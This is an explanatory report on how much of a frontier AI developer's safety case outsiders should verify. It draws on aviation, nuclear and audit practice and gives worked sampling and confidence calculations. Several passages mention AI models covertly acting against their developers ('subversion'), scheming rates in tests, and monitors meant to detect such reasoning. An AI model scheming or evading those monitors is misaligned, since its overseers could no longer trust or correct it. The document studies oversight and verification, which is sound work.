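# How much of an AI developer's safety case should be independently verified, and can a shared method stop developers choosing the most lenient regime?

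## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to verify one independently?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable in existence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, and then it goes to whoever must decide, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

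In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results justify the conclusion, not just present them. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some early sketches of safety cases in 2024, it wrote that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages but should still be a "clear and checkable argument".

### The parts of a safety case, on an invented example

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model on its website and claims that the model cannot give serious help with a biological attack. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe first among four categories of argument that a developer could use. This category is the simplest to follow because it doesn't depend on safeguards or on how the model tends to behave. A very small version might look like this.

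| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The conclusion the developer wants others to accept | For the next six months, on this website and with its present tools, the model cannot give serious help to an attacker with basic training in biology |
| Sub-claims | Narrower statements that together should establish the top claim | (1) The company's list covers every hard step of an attack. (2) At each step the model adds little to what a search engine provides. (3) The tests brought out the best the model can do. (4) No update in the six months will make the model better at biology |
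| Argument step | The reason why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim above them | If the model adds little at every hard step, it adds little to the attack as a whole |
| Evidence | The records behind each sub-claim | Notes of an expert workshop on the list; a trial comparing volunteers who had the model with volunteers who had only a search engine; a report by outside testers; the company's release plan |
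| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step | The trial counted the model's refusals as failures |

The main conclusion loses its support if any one of the four sub-claims fails. For example, if the third fails because the testers used clumsy prompts, the low scores behind the second are very weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get out of the model.

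The defeater in the table concerns evidence. A model that refuses a question may still hold the answer, and a user who gets past the refusal will obtain it. A different defeater would challenge a claim. For example, the list of hard steps might leave out diagnosing failed experiments, where an experienced adviser is most useful. The argument step has a weakness too, since a little help at each of several steps might add up to serious help overall. The conclusion would then not follow, even if every test result were accurate and every sub-claim true. A developer writing a good case looks for such objections, writes them down and answers them, or else settles for a weaker top claim.

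Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case that, for illustration, defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better software around the model, and for some additional training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. No trial with volunteers can measure a probability that small. The developer has to argue from the test scores to that figure, so a reviewer who looks only at the scores will miss much of what could be wrong.

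Some published AI work gives little argument for why its evidence supports its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a framework that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

### Where the method comes from

Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. In the best-known example, a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people.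 Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation.

Papers by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. extended the method to frontier AI in 2024. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases, and its researchers later built templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

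Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Most practitioners consider them effective, they report, while critics say they give false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could produce such cases, because the AI literature mostly places the argument at the point of release, when the model already exists. They argue that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Writing the case at the end also limits independent verification, because outsiders can check test results but have little record of the choices that shaped the model.

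### What developers produce now

Readers easily confuse the safety frameworks and safety cases that companies publish. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them, while a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer making a safety case cannot just show that it followed its own framework. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

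Anthropic's Risk Reports fall somewhere between the two. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic evaluates how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose in several categories, given their capabilities and the measures in place. The report thus covers the company's models together. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the August 2026 edition as divided by risk type, threat model and AI model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports, with separate provisions on their contents, redactions and external review.

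At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board and has no financial stake in the company, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, thezvi notes.

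OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, treats each training run separately. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.) OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that this documentation amounts to one yet. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment.

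The fullest account of OpenAI's procedure comes from the Chinese financial press. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that the safety case must cover three technical layers: training that makes misbehaviour less likely, containment of the model in a sealed computing environment, and live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Another member of the team looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the people running the training must respond. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI is to begin a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

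According to 卜, the promise to publish covers the findings of investigations into serious incidents. The safety cases themselves go to internal oversight bodies, and auditors get enough access to check their contents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the guidelines are a good list and would be far better than present practice if OpenAI carried them out in full, but that they are not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

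By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" take part in these decisions, so their role in any given case is uncertain. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says explains how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. This is a framework in the sense above and does not contain an argument about a particular model.

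Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a level at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists three internal bodies that may review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

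### Testing, verifying, reviewing and auditing

When a company announces that outsiders have "evaluated" its model, they may have done any of four quite different things.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. In the biological example, outside biologists might write their own questions and report the model's scores. They can do this without knowing what the company claims, and their results may be only loosely relevant to the safety case.

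Verifying a claim means checking whether a particular statement by the developer is true. Here the outsider would take the second sub-claim, obtain the raw transcripts of the trial, find out how the company scored refusals, and perhaps rerun part of the trial. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has this form. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo are to work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training gave no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

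Reviewing an argument means checking whether its conclusion would follow if all the evidence were sound. Only this activity directly addresses the flaw in the example's argument step, where small amounts of help add up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this kind of review in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

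An audit of an organisation checks its conduct, such as whether the company kept to the release plan, repeated its tests after each update, and gave the dissent report's author enough time to write it. A company can pass such an audit even if its safety argument is poor. It can also have a good argument that relies on procedures nobody follows.

Any of the four can be independent or not. Independent verification requires a party that the developer neither owns nor controls, and evidence beyond the developer's word. OpenAI's dissent report does not meet the first condition because its author works on the team, and an outside expert who reads only the company's summary does not meet the second.

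### Trigger and depth

A rule on outside checks must specify when a check is required and how deep it must go. The trigger might be a capability that a model has reached, the size of a training run, a serious incident or a date. Depth is how much of the safety case an outsider checks, and "how much" can mean at least four things.

- **Share of claims.** A reviewer who has checked three of the four sub-claims in the example has covered 75% of them. If the fourth is false, the top claim still falls, so the percentage says little unless the reader knows which claims are load-bearing.
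- **Strength of evidence.** The same reviewer could check all four by interviewing the company's biologists, or could spend months repeating the trial.
- **Access.** With an ordinary account on the website, nobody can tell whether refusals are hiding an ability. That takes a version of the model without the refusals, or the company's internal records.
- **Frequency.** A check in January does not cover the tools that the company adds in June. The August Risk Report described the situation on 15 July, a gap that thezvi thought would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seemed "quite a while".

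When time and staff are limited, more of one of these measures usually means less of another. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed the AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale that combines several of them.

A proposal can specify when a safety case is required without specifying how thoroughly it should be verified. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covers such a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, but leave open how the limits would be enforced. They favour basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but outsiders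 cannot verify them because they come from internal code. Under such a rule, an outsider would have to check whether a model is about to pass the limit, as well as checking the safety case.

Altman and Brockman also want the standards to be common to all developers, so that a company which takes more precautions does not fall behind. As an example, OpenAI says it suspended training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. How much of a safety case should an independent party check before anyone relies on it? Can a developer escape the check by choosing a more lenient reviewer, or by regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging its location, structure or releases so that weaker rules apply?

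## How do other safety-critical industries decide how much an outsider must check?

Engineers, accountants and nuclear inspectors already have rules for how much to check, and none of them checks everything. Each rule settles one part of the question: who does the checking, which tasks need a second person, how much evidence must support the reviewer's conclusion, or where inspectors look when they cannot look everywhere.

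### IEC 61508: how far the assessor stands from the project

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers assess the risk, work out how much the safety system must reduce it, and express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The SIL determines how independent of the project the assessor must be. If a system has functions at different levels, the highest level determines the independence required, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

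For hazard analysis and plant operation, the standard uses the worst possible consequence instead of the SIL. Both scales have the same steps, so one table can show them, although a SIL does not measure deaths.

| Assessor | SIL 1; minor injury | SIL 2; serious permanent injury or one death | SIL 3; several deaths | SIL 4; very many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Sometimes enough | Not enough | Not enough |
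| Independent department | Not required | Sometimes required | Sometimes enough | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | Not required | Not required | Sometimes required | Required |

In the two middle columns, the choice of assessor depends on the project. A team should use the more independent assessor if it has never built anything similar, if its design is complex, or if its technology is new.

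The standard allows an "independent organisation" to be part of the same company if it has the necessary skills and its own management and resources. Such a unit would not provide independent verification in the sense used for AI developers, because the developer owns it. The table also does not specify how much of the work the assessor examines.

### DO-178C: which tasks need a second person

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and elsewhere use DO-178C to approve aircraft software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from level A for catastrophic effects to level E for no effect on safety. Levels A to D each have a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements, while level E has none. Under the European regulator EASA's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne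 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy every objective for its software's level and must satisfy some of them "with independence".

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, publishes a count of these objectives. Another widely quoted count is lower by three at every level.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | With independence (Rapita Systems) | With independence (lower count) |
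|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 (46%) | 30 (42%) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 (30%) | 18 (26%) |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 (13%) | 5 (8%) |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 (19%) | 2 (8%) |

The lower count is probably right. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies three objectives on dealings with the certification authority that stay the same from level D to level A. Wrongly including them would make the count exactly three too high. Both counts give level B 13 more objectives with independence than level C, which matches the additions Holloway and Graydon list. In both, fewer than half of the objectives need a second person, even where a fault could bring down the aircraft.

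Independence also means less here than an outsider might expect. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another toolmaker, summarises the official explanation. Someone other than the person who developed the item must verify it, but both can work for the same company and report to the same manager. A suitably qualified tool can also do the verification. The aim is to stop one engineer's misreading of a requirement from affecting both the code and its test. The person who writes the code therefore may not write the tests of its low-level requirements, but may write tests of the high-level requirements, because engineers usually develop those requirements together. Aviation authorities provide outside scrutiny by auditing the work at set stages.

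Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the safety argument that DO-178C implies, but found that for most groups of objectives, neither the document nor its official commentary explains why meeting them is enough. The committee behind DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but its members disagreed about the reasons, and even more about why an objective belonged at one level and not another. The percentages in the table therefore rest on experience and negotiation, and an AI regulator who copied them would be adopting a judgement made about aircraft.

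The software's level comes from a separate safety assessment, which DO-178C does not cover. Holloway and Graydon warn that engineers who assign level D to software whose failure could destroy the aircraft are more likely to introduce critical errors and to miss them.

### Financial audit: how sure the reviewer claims to be

Accountants adjust the strength of their conclusions. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's report on its carbon emissions. It distinguishes two kinds of engagement.

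For reasonable assurance, the level an ordinary financial audit gives, the reviewer collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The reviewer then gives an opinion, for example that the emissions report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, often mainly interviews and checks on whether the figures look plausible, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The reviewer then reports only that nothing came to their attention that suggests a material error.

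An error is material if it could plausibly change a decision by someone relying on the report. Financial auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit when they set the threshold for material errors. At a company with a pre-tax profit of £100 million, they would look for errors that reach £5 million, alone or together, and would look hardest at the accounts where such errors are likely. The threshold stays the same if the company buys limited assurance, which gives the reviewer less confidence in the conclusion, because readers still need the same information.

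In many reports on AI models, testers describe trying for some weeks to draw out a dangerous behaviour and failing. This has the form of limited assurance but is not labelled as such, so a hurried reader may mistake it for an opinion that the model is safe. Accountants use fixed wording to prevent this mistake.

Materiality is harder to apply to safety cases, because safety claims can't be added up like sums of money. In the biological example, one false sub-claim out of four was enough to invalidate the conclusion. A materiality rule for safety cases would have to treat an error as material if it could change the decision to release the model, however small the error looks by itself.

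### Nuclear power: where the inspectors look

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, examines only a sample of each safety case. The operator remains responsible for safety and must get an independent assessment of any important case, by people who did not write it, before submitting it. ONR's specialists then choose what to examine. They spend more effort where an accident could do more harm, and within a case they concentrate on the parts that matter most to safety or contain something new. If they find a weakness, they can widen the sample, since the same weakness may exist elsewhere, or withhold permission.

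The site licence also requires operators to classify each modification of the plant by its safety significance, and ONR can require its agreement before the most significant ones go ahead. This rule is a trigger in the sense used for AI safety cases. For example, an operator may have to wait for ONR's agreement before changing the reactor's cooling, but not before repainting a store room.

A sample can miss a single serious fault, and the chance of that can be calculated. ONR can accept this risk because others have already examined the whole case and its inspectors know the main ways a reactor fails. Someone sampling an AI safety case today could not rely on an earlier examination of the whole case or on knowing the main ways an AI system fails.

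### Nimrod: an independent adviser who did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

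BAE Systems drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the third, between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot duct, was in both groups, and BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work.

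QinetiQ failed to check nearly everything an independent adviser is there to check. Haddon-Cave found that it had not read BAE Systems' reports or tested the work in any other way, and had not made sure that evidence supported the risk ratings. The officer who signed the safety case for the ministry had not checked it carefully either, as *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books recounts. A reader would have needed no special expertise to notice that two in five hazards were still open.

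The timing of the Nimrod safety case made things worse. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes a case prepared retrospectively, at a cost of £400,000, for an aircraft whose design had contained the danger for years, so the engineers were documenting decisions that other people had already made.

Some specialists have since questioned relying so heavily on a single safety case. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby grants that safety cases leave more room for innovation than fixed standards do, but suggests that the long discussion behind a standard, and the skills that develop around it, may give stronger support than one company's case.

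### Boeing 737 MAX: the manufacturer checks for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises certain Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf. It keeps approval of the items it considers most important and delegates the rest. Boeing first designed its MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tailplane about four times as far. In October 2019, an international team of aviation authorities that had reviewed the certification concluded that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete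 function, and that FAA staff knew too little about it to judge Boeing's work independently.

The FAA thus never assessed the extended system as a whole. It also missed an assumption about pilots. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", one step below "hazardous", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tailplane's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots did not face the several simultaneous alarms that the real crews did. The rating mattered because in aviation a lower rating calls for less analysis.

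The two failures would need different remedies. QinetiQ had access and did not use it, so requiring it to read a minimum amount, and to prove it had done so, might have helped. A more thorough initial check of the 737 MAX would have examined MCAS before Boeing extended it, so the FAA needed a rule requiring a new assessment of the software after that change.

### Have AI safety cases left this tradition behind?

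Feakins and colleagues argue that the people writing safety cases for frontier AI have adopted the name and the basic idea but few of the methods. The papers that introduced the approach justify it by its use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. This justification holds only if AI safety cases also use those industries' techniques. Otherwise, a developer releasing a model is just presenting evidence, and Feakins and colleagues would prefer that it call this something else.

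AI safety cases most lack the risk management that should underlie the argument. Safety engineers in other industries begin before there is a design. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, remove the hazards they can, and reduce the others. They record what still needs doing in a hazard log. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation expects this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. AI safety cases mostly start with tests on a finished model.

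A research agenda by Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggests a separate safety case for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up a process whose stages affect one another. They also read the agenda as implying that arguments about training and organisational culture matter only for weak systems. They think the opposite is more plausible, since an opaque and powerful model needs a careful organisation around it. None of the AI safety case documents they list had gone through formal peer review.

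Some of this is less true than it was. OpenAI now promises, in its guidelines for training runs, to make the argument while it can still change the model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues touch on the whole life of a system, and that Clymer and colleagues think their own framework could extend to decisions about training.

The Nimrod's safety case also complicates the argument. It came from inside the tradition, with a list of hazards and an independent adviser, and still failed. But it was written long after the aircraft was designed, which is the practice Feakins and colleagues criticise in AI.

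The hazard log is probably the most useful practice for outside reviewers of AI to borrow from these industries. Because the Nimrod's hazards were listed, Haddon-Cave could report that 40% of them were open. If an AI developer hands over only its test results, the reviewer cannot tell which dangers the developer noticed but did not address.

### What carries over to AI

Grading by severity carries over best to AI. Feakins and colleagues compare SILs with Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which likewise require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous. But SILs are based on industry standards, while each AI developer sets its own levels under voluntary commitments. Safety engineers have also long had reservations about SILs, so resembling them doesn't guarantee that the AI levels are good.

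If the IEC 61508 table were applied to frontier AI, a developer that worries about an event with thousands of deaths would be in the last column, where the assessor must come from an independent organisation. Even one column to the left, the novelty of the technology and the lack of experience with similar designs would be reasons to use an independent organisation.

Severity grading may not distinguish between frontier models, though. Feakins and colleagues note that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Every frontier model would then get the highest grade, which wouldn't help anyone decide where to spend a reviewer's time. Grading the claims instead of the models would avoid this. A claim that the model cannot help build a biological weapon would go to an outside organisation, while a claim about how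 often it gets legal citations wrong could go to another department of the developer.

Most of the detailed tasks in DO-178C do not apply to language models. Many of them check one document against another, such as source code against low-level requirements, or low-level requirements against high-level ones. A language model has no low-level requirements, and its behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers that a reviewer cannot read like code. The principle of separating author from tester still applies. A team that has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests should not write the only tests of whether it refuses, because those tests will probably miss any danger the team overlooked in training.

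Aviation also relies on designs that change slowly. The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product, and Holloway and Graydon see wisdom in this, because the strength of the argument depends on details found only in an actual project. Airliners stay in production for decades, but an AI company may replace its model within months and change the tools around it in the meantime, so an approval for one specific product would soon be out of date. ONR's practice of classifying each modification looks more useful for AI, provided that someone outside the company can see how the company classifies its changes.

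Failure statistics transfer least well to AI. Rapita Systems gives a maximum failure rate of one in a billion for catastrophic conditions, which aviation counts per flight hour. Engineers can support such a figure partly with long records on parts and earlier aircraft. But the figure applies to the aircraft system. For the software, DO-178C relies on its objectives rather than a measured failure rate. AI developers have no comparable records. Some of their users also try to make the model fail, so a month without failures is weak evidence that the model will withstand the next attempt.

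Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They mention work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% of test scenarios. Nobody knows how to convert these rates into a yearly probability of harm, and a reviewer should not let a developer present them as one.

How much an outsider checks therefore has to depend mainly on the severity grade, which someone must choose correctly. Boeing chose too low a grade for MCAS, and BAE Systems left hazard H73 ungraded. AI developers currently choose their own grades. An outside reviewer would do well to start with the list of hazards and the reasons for each grade before deciding how much of the remaining case to examine.

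## Can the amount of checking be calculated?

A reviewer can calculate how much to check once the purpose of the checking is clear. If the purpose is to find out whether a developer keeps careful records, the reviewer calculates the size of a random sample. If it is to decide whether to rely on a safety case, the calculation starts from how doubtful each essential claim is. If the developer might mislead the reviewer, the calculation depends on how often checks happen and what the developer loses if caught. The arithmetic is simple in all three cases, but the inputs are hard to obtain. The inputs in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is named.

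### Sampling a large file

Suppose a developer hands over a very large file of test records, and a fraction p of them are faulty. A record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n records are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The reviewer's chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the records are faulty, checking 59 at random gives a just over 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record. That chance is about the same whether the file holds ten thousand records or a million.

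A very small sample can expose very careless work. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open, so an adviser who read the entries for six randomly chosen hazards would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one open hazard.

The formula assumes that the reviewer has the complete file, chooses records at random and recognises every fault in those it checks. It also assumes a file so large that removing a few records doesn't change the odds. In a short list, each check leaves fewer records that could contain a fault, so the reviewer needs fewer checks for the same share of faults.

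| Faulty items | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% of a very large file | 59 |
| 1% of a very large file | 299 |
| 5 claims in a list of 100 | 45 |
| 1 claim in a list of 100 | 95 |

The last row matters most for a safety case. If a single false claim among 100 is enough to invalidate the conclusion, a reviewer who checks n of them at random has an n% chance of finding it. A sample of 59 would miss it 41% of the time. Sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread carelessness than at finding one false claim on which the conclusion depends. This is less of a problem for financial auditors, who can accept errors below a materiality threshold.

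A dishonest developer makes the problem worse because it also decides how many items to falsify. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the checking of data as a game because the party under inspection can manipulate the data to conceal what it has done. A developer with one inconvenient result needs to misstate only that result. If the reviewer chooses items at random, the developer can't hide the result where it expects nobody to look, but the reviewer still has to check nearly everything to be confident of finding it.

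Reviewers also overlook faults in items they do check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three yearly audits it rises to 68.6% if the auditor draws a new sample each year and does not make the same oversight twice, though an AI company may have replaced the model by the third audit.

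A reviewer with the same 80% detection rate who checked all 100 claims in the table's last row would still have an 80% chance of finding the false one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends improving detection and checking more where deficiencies are likely, over adding auditors. For a safety case, this suggests sampling bulk material such as transcripts and logs, and reviewing each claim that the safety case depends on.

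### A doubt budget for load-bearing claims

A reviewer may not have time to review in depth every claim the safety case depends on. A doubt budget is a way to decide which of these claims to review.

Here, a claim's doubt means the probability that it is false. If the top claim follows from the sub-claims, it can be false only if at least one of them is false, so its doubt is at most the sum of theirs. This limit holds even if the sub-claims are not independent. If two of them tend to be false together, the sum counts those cases twice and so overestimates the doubt.

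Now suppose a reviewer examines a claim with a doubt of 10% and finds nothing wrong. How much doubt remains? Imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are false. A reviewer who catches 80% of false claims rejects 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with the 900 true ones. Of the 920 claims that pass, 20 are false, which is 2.2%. In general, a clean review by someone who catches faults with probability d reduces a doubt of x to:

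x(1 − d) / (1 − xd)

This assumes that the reviewer never rejects a true claim, and that the result for one claim carries no information about the others.

Take a case with five sub-claims, and suppose the people deciding on release will accept a total doubt of at most 8%.

| Sub-claim | Doubt before review | Doubt after a clean review (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2.2% |
| B | 4% | 0.8% |
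| C | 3% | 0.6% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% |
| E | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 20% | 4.2% |

Clean reviews of A and B bring the total from 20% down to about 9%, which is still too high. A clean review of C brings it to about 6.6%, so three reviews are enough. The reviewer can't skip A, however laborious it is to check, because clean reviews of the other four would leave the total at just over 12%.

The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. A reviewer who catches only half of all faults would leave a doubt of 10.3% even after clean reviews of all five claims, so no amount of checking by that person would meet the limit. A rule that specifies the number of claims or weeks, but not how good the reviewer must be, could require a lot of work without providing much assurance.

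In this example, the chance that at least one of the three reviews finds a fault is up to 13.6%. If one does, the reviewer would have reason to increase the doubts about the claims nobody has checked.

### What Assurance 2.0 does with such numbers

Adding up doubts is a method from Assurance 2.0, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to writing and examining safety cases. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they call for stricter assessment of evidence and reasoning, and for an active search for defeaters to counter safety-case writers' bias towards their own conclusion. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess confidence in four ways: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives challenge, and what risks remain. Probability supplements the other three, and the assessor calculates it only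 for an argument that has already passed the logical test.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the sum for general use, because it gives very low confidence near the top of any large argument and takes little account of how the argument works. Sub-claims can support a conclusion in different ways, and the right calculation depends on how they support it. They illustrate this with three sub-claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

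| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may be related in any way | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (here 50%, 30% and 20% of it) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
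| Each removes doubts about the same conclusion in a different, independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three inputs give anything from 55% to 99.7%. A developer that wants a high number has a motive to describe its claims as independent lines of support even when the conclusion needs all of them. An outside reviewer should therefore check how the claims fit together before looking at any percentages. If the conclusion needs every claim, the top two rows apply, and the sum is the safer choice because it doesn't require independence.

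Supporting a weak claim with a second kind of evidence can also reduce doubt, as the bottom row suggests. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives an assessor 95% confidence in a claim, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are different and independent enough, the combined figure falls to 89.5%, lower than for testing alone.

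*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The argument claimed that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the model. The illustrative confidences in the evidence for these steps were 60%, 90% and 80%, and there were some further doubts about side conditions. Multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gave a total above 100%, which left no confidence in the claim.

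They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the conclusion and found that each of the seven components (three pieces of evidence and four side conditions) needed about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, and the example was only a small fragment of a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence among the calculation's assumptions, but correcting this does not change the result. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and found that multiplying the estimates is exactly right here, because each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

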